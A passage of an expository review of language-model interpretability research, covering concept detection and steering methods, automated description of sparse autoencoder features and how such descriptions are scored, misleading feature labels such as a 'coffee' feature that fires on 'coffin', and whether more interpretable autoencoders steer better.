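| Mean difference, weight gradients | 100.0 | 12.8 | 96.1 | 21.3 | 95.3 | 39.0 |

The logistic probe detected all three concepts perfectly but had little effect on the output. Across all models and tasks, the mean difference in activations was the best main method for detection, and the mean difference in weight gradients was the best for intervention. One exception is the logistic probe for country in Mistral-7B, which had an intervention score of 43.0, higher than any of the six main methods Drechsel and Herbold built from these signals.

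The paper doesn't report how often the method that was best at detection was also best at intervention, but its detailed results for five models and eight tasks allow a count. Among the six methods, the same one was best at both in 8 of the 40 model-task combinations, and six of those 8 involved ties. Picking a method at random would find the best one for intervention in about 7 of the 40.

Gradients have a partly built-in advantage on the intervention score, because a gradient shows how to change the probability of the target word and the score measures that change. An activation feature comes from text in which the word has already appeared. Adding it earlier may make the later layers respond as if the model had just read the word, as seems to happen with the "primary" feature.

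Drechsel and Herbold also chose layers by their detection scores, and this choice favoured some interventions over others. When they used all layers at once, activation gradients lost most of their advantage over activations, but weight gradients kept theirs.

SAE features were worse at detection than the mean difference in activations and had the lowest average intervention score of any method, 0.050. For emotion in GPT-2, the chosen SAE feature separated the concept from neutral text with an AUROC of only 0.50, compared with 0.85 for the mean difference. The other methods use labelled examples to build a direction for the concept, while with an SAE, the choice is limited to the features it already has. Combining up to 128 SAE features changed the results only modestly.

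The comparison probably understates how well SAE features can steer, because the researchers chose features by their activations on the target word rather than by their effect on the output. Choosing features by their activations just before the word raised the average intervention score to 0.075 but lowered detection in all ten models. The researchers did not try choosing features by Arad and colleagues' output score.

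Drechsel and Herbold also tried a hybrid feature that reads from activations and writes using weight gradients. In tests on five models and eight tasks, it generally did better at both detection and intervention than similar features built from one signal, but it didn't consistently beat the simple averages.

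## Scoring explanations by what a feature responds to and what it causes

A researcher who trains a probe starts with a property and looks for it in the activations, whereas in automated interpretation a language model describes what a given feature represents. Neuronpedia gets most of its labels this way because SAEs can have millions of features, too many for people to describe by hand.

### Predicting where a feature fires

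Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline of this kind. They ran each SAE over ten million tokens of web text and collected passages of 32 tokens that activate each feature. Llama 3.1 70B read 40 of these passages, with the active tokens marked, and wrote a short description. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The main ways of scoring these predictions are:

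- Simulation: the model predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- Detection: the model decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage.
- Fuzzing: the model sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

Simulation was the standard method, but it costs at least five times as much as fuzzing or detection. For an SAE with 131,000 features in Gemma-2-9B, the median score was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection. Random descriptions scored 0.51 on both, about the same as guessing. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of the descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

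None of these scores depends on the feature's decoder vector, so a high score is evidence about a feature's input role alone.

The same is true of a more recent score from Wang and colleagues' *Beyond Token Scale*. It is the harmonic mean of the share of active passages that match the description and the share of inactive passages that don't. A vague description that matches every active passage but also half of the inactive ones scores 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. Wang and colleagues measured steering separately.

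The choice of passages also affects the description. When shown one feature's strongest activations, the language model described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When shown a wider sample, it also included "buff" and "Buffy", which raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95. For a feature related to food, the wider sample hid the pattern, and the score fell from 0.89 to 0.57.

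Another feature, in layer 8, often fires on "is". Its description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The language model could recognise verbs that fit the description when they were marked, but these verbs are too common for it to tell from them which passages activate the feature. Say-X features also tend to fire on words like "is", and neither score shows whether this feature is one of them.

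### Coffee and coffins

A plausible label can also be wrong about what activates a feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines a feature in layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B that Neuronpedia labels "references to coffee". The feature activates on the token "coff", which occurs in both "coffee" and "coffin".

They then strongly suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model wrote about a "casket", whereas without the intervention it wrote about a "coffin". The model stayed on the subject but changed the word, which fits a feature tied to the letters "coff" better than one for coffee or for death.

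An ordinary scoring test could easily miss this error. Suppose it uses 100 active and 100 inactive passages, and only two of the active ones mention coffins. A scorer relying on the coffee label would get those two wrong, which would lower the detection score by just one percentage point. Amplifying the feature might not reveal the mistake either, because a model that favours "coff" will probably write "coffee" more often than "coffin".

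A better test would use passages that should distinguish the label from its closest alternatives. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate features with similar decoder vectors, since random inactive passages rarely contain the relevant words. Ma and colleagues used a stricter version of this idea by having a language model search for counterexamples to supposed reasoning features.

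Ronge and colleagues found other misleading labels. A feature in layer 18, labelled as references to drinks such as wine and coffee, doesn't activate on the word "coffee" by itself but does activate after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". A feature in layer 15, labelled as mentions of climate change, is active on almost 97% of tokens, so the label can't describe most of its activity.

These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common such errors are. Other features fit their labels well. One in layer 18 fires on words for coffee in English, German and Japanese. When Ronge and colleagues amplified it, the model named coffee instead of a margarita as its favourite drink.

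### Scores for untrained transformers

Even an accurate description may tell us little about what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that explanation scores can look similar for SAEs trained on ordinary transformers and SAEs trained on randomly initialised ones, which have the same architecture but have not been trained on text.

Even in an untrained model, "river" and "lake" have different embeddings, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires only on "river". The description "the word river" would be correct and would score well, even though the model does nothing useful with the distinction.

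The result therefore weakens high scores as evidence that an SAE has found concepts the model learned in training. It does not show that the descriptions are wrong, or that the scores fail to distinguish good descriptions from bad ones. It also casts less doubt on features such as the multilingual coffee feature. Nothing in an untrained model would make the vectors for the English, German and Japanese words for coffee similar, so a feature that covers all three probably depends on training.

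Output tests can also give positive results on untrained models. If a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, moving the residual stream towards the vector for "river" tends to raise the logit of "river" even before training. A researcher would therefore need to run the output test on an untrained model too.

Paulo and colleagues used a different control, an SAE with random weights applied to a trained language model. Descriptions of the SAE's features scored only 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, so these scores can distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one. They may still fail to show whether the underlying model has learned anything.

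In image models, the scores may not even distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that existing interpretability measures did not do so reliably. They instead score how well groups of features match concepts that people have marked in images, then subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. If the trained SAE scores 0.60 and the untrained one 0.45, the result is 0.15.

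Klotz and colleagues also changed one attribute of an image at a time, such as a bird's belly from plain to striped, and checked whether the matching features turned on or off. This tests the input role causally because it changes the input and measures the feature. Features in larger SAEs matched the marked concepts better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes.

### Describing a feature by its effects

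The scores described so far would undervalue a feature that has a simple effect but a complicated trigger. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B that makes the model write words about reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next. Those contexts are hard to describe in a sentence, and the feature's detection score was only 0.6.

They introduced intervention scoring for features of this kind. For each feature, they took 40 passages that activate it and cut each one off at the first active token. In ten of them, they amplified the feature and showed Llama-3.1-8B which next tokens became more likely. Llama then wrote a description of the effect, such as "numbers". They used the other 30 passages for scoring, letting the model write up to eight more tokens with and without the intervention. The score is

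S = average of [log p(z | text with intervention) − log p(z | text without intervention)]

where z is the description and p is the probability that a language model gives it after reading the text. If "numbers" has a probability of 2% after the altered text and 0.5% after the normal text, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39.

A very strong intervention can make almost any feature easy to describe, because the model then repeats a single word. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength for each feature until the intervention changed the next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, measured by KL divergence.

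In layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, meaning that features whose triggers were hard to describe tended to have effects that were somewhat easier to describe. The real features scored higher than features from a random SAE, and their own descriptions scored higher than descriptions of other features.

The two scores are for different descriptions, so the correlation does not mean that good descriptions of triggers are bad descriptions of effects. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote the descriptions of triggers, and an eight-billion-parameter model wrote the descriptions of effects. The correlation also varied with depth. It was weak in early layers, because intervention scores there were low for nearly all features. It was also weak in layer 41, for reasons that are unclear.

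### Testing a description on both sides

To find out whether one description can cover both roles, researchers have to test the same description on each. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, did this for SAE features and ordinary neurons in Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and GPT-2 small. They compared three sources of information for the language model that writes the description:

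- MaxAct uses the texts that activate the feature most strongly.
- VocabProj uses the tokens at the top and bottom of the feature's logit-lens list.
- TokenChange uses the tokens whose logits change most when researchers amplify the feature in 32 random passages.

For the input test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The description passes if the feature's average peak activation is higher on the first five, even by a tiny amount. If a sparse feature does not activate on any of the ten sentences, its description fails.

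For the output test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated one set of texts by steering the model with the feature and two more by steering it with random features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets matched the feature's description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Half of the 12 short texts in each set came from pushing the feature's activation below zero, which may suppress the described concept and make the right set harder to recognise.

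The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each test. For the "combined data" column, the language model received all three kinds of information at once. The "joined descriptions" column shows results for the three finished descriptions put together.

| Features and test | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | Combined data | Joined descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, residual SAEs: input | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 66.6 | 57.7 |
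| Gemma-2-2B, residual SAEs: output | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP SAEs: input | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 55.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP SAEs: output | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual SAEs: input | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 36.0 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual SAEs: output | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 71.2 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, neurons: input | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 86.2 | 84.9 |
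| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, neurons: output | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 44.6 |

MaxAct was the best single source for the input test in every case. It was weakest on the output test for Gemma's MLP features, where its descriptions passed 35.1% of the time, barely more than guessing. A user who chose one of these features by its standard label would have almost no idea how steering it would affect the model's output.

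Gur-Arieh and colleagues say the two output-based methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, beat MaxAct on the output test for every model and type of feature. But on Llama's residual features, MaxAct beat VocabProj and nearly tied with TokenChange.

Combining the data helped most with Gemma's residual features, raising pass rates by about ten percentage points on the input test and eight on the output test over the best single source for each. Information about a feature's effects therefore also helped predict what activates it. Joining the finished descriptions gave higher output scores but mostly lower input scores, perhaps because a joined description gives the judge three chances to find a match. For neurons, VocabProj alone had the highest output score, by a small margin.

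The input results for neurons and SAE features are not directly comparable. Neurons are active on most text, so even a useless description should pass about half the time. Most SAE features are inactive on most text, so a description can fail because none of the ten sentences activated the feature.

### Triggers and effects that belong together

Some features make sense only when a description covers both what triggers them and what they cause. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post about the same research, describes a feature in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on words for events, such as "Election" and "Inauguration", and promotes units of time, such as "day" and "year". This suggests that the feature helps the model write phrases like "election year" and "inauguration day". Another feature fires on sentences about business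 competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

To see how common this is, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand:

- 41% of the pairs were similar.
- 23% described different aspects that fit together, like events and units of time.
- In 23%, VocabProj gave a more general version of the same concept.
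- 13% had no clear connection.

So 59% of the pairs differed in some way, whereas Liu and colleagues found that 70.7% of features had triggers and effects with different meanings. Both figures exclude features whose descriptions failed the researchers' tests, and the definitions of "different" don't match exactly.

Descriptions of a feature's effects can also help find what triggers it. In some Gemma-2 SAEs, up to 29% of features never fire on the sample texts, so MaxAct has no activating examples to use. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts from the words these features promote or suppress, and activated 62% of the residual features and 9% of the MLP features they tried. In most of these cases, the beginning-of-text marker followed by one word was enough. These features can therefore fire, but such a short prompt is unusual, and they may still be inactive on nearly all ordinary text.

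The output-based methods are also supposed to require less computation. To describe every MLP neuron in Gemma-2-2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate about 3.9 × 10¹⁶ calculations for MaxAct, 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for VocabProj and 9.9 × 10¹³ for TokenChange. The TokenChange figure looks much too low. By their formula, it covers only about eight runs over the 32 passages, but the method needs a separate run for each of the model's roughly 240,000 neurons. That would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ calculations, more than 70 times as many as MaxAct, which records all the neurons in a single run. TokenChange still requires little computation to describe a few features.

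### Whether more interpretable SAEs steer better

Many researchers choose SAEs by their explanation scores and then use them for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs to test whether those with higher scores steer better. For each SAE, a language model described 1,000 features and predicted which new passages would activate them. Its average accuracy was the SAE's interpretability score. The researchers then steered with 100 of the features and rated the results with AxBench.

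Kendall's rank coefficient between the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298. Without ties, the coefficient is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable one also steered better, minus the share in which it steered worse. The rankings therefore agreed on about 65% of pairs and disagreed on about 35%.

The relationship depended on how many features were active per token. The coefficient was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features, and −0.22 among those with about 520. Each group had only 15 SAEs, so the negative value could easily be due to chance.

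When Wang and colleagues selected features by Δ Token Confidence, their measure of the change in the model's certainty, the coefficient fell to 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.22). They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively.

The experiment doesn't quite test that claim. Wang and colleagues recalculated the steering score for the selected features but kept using the average interpretability score for the whole SAE. A low coefficient shows that an SAE's average interpretability is only weakly related to how well its best steering features work. Those features could still be unusually easy or hard to interpret. Some of the selected groups were also very small, which makes their steering scores noisier and would weaken any correlation.

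The labels may also account for some of the gap. The descriptions used as steering targets came from texts that activate each feature. If the target for the feature in layer 19 were "political events", the judge might give it a low concept rating for making the model write "day" and "year", even though its decoder vector suggests that effect. Repeating the experiment with descriptions of effects as the targets would show whether interpretable features steer poorly or whether the usual labels describe what activates the features instead of what they cause.
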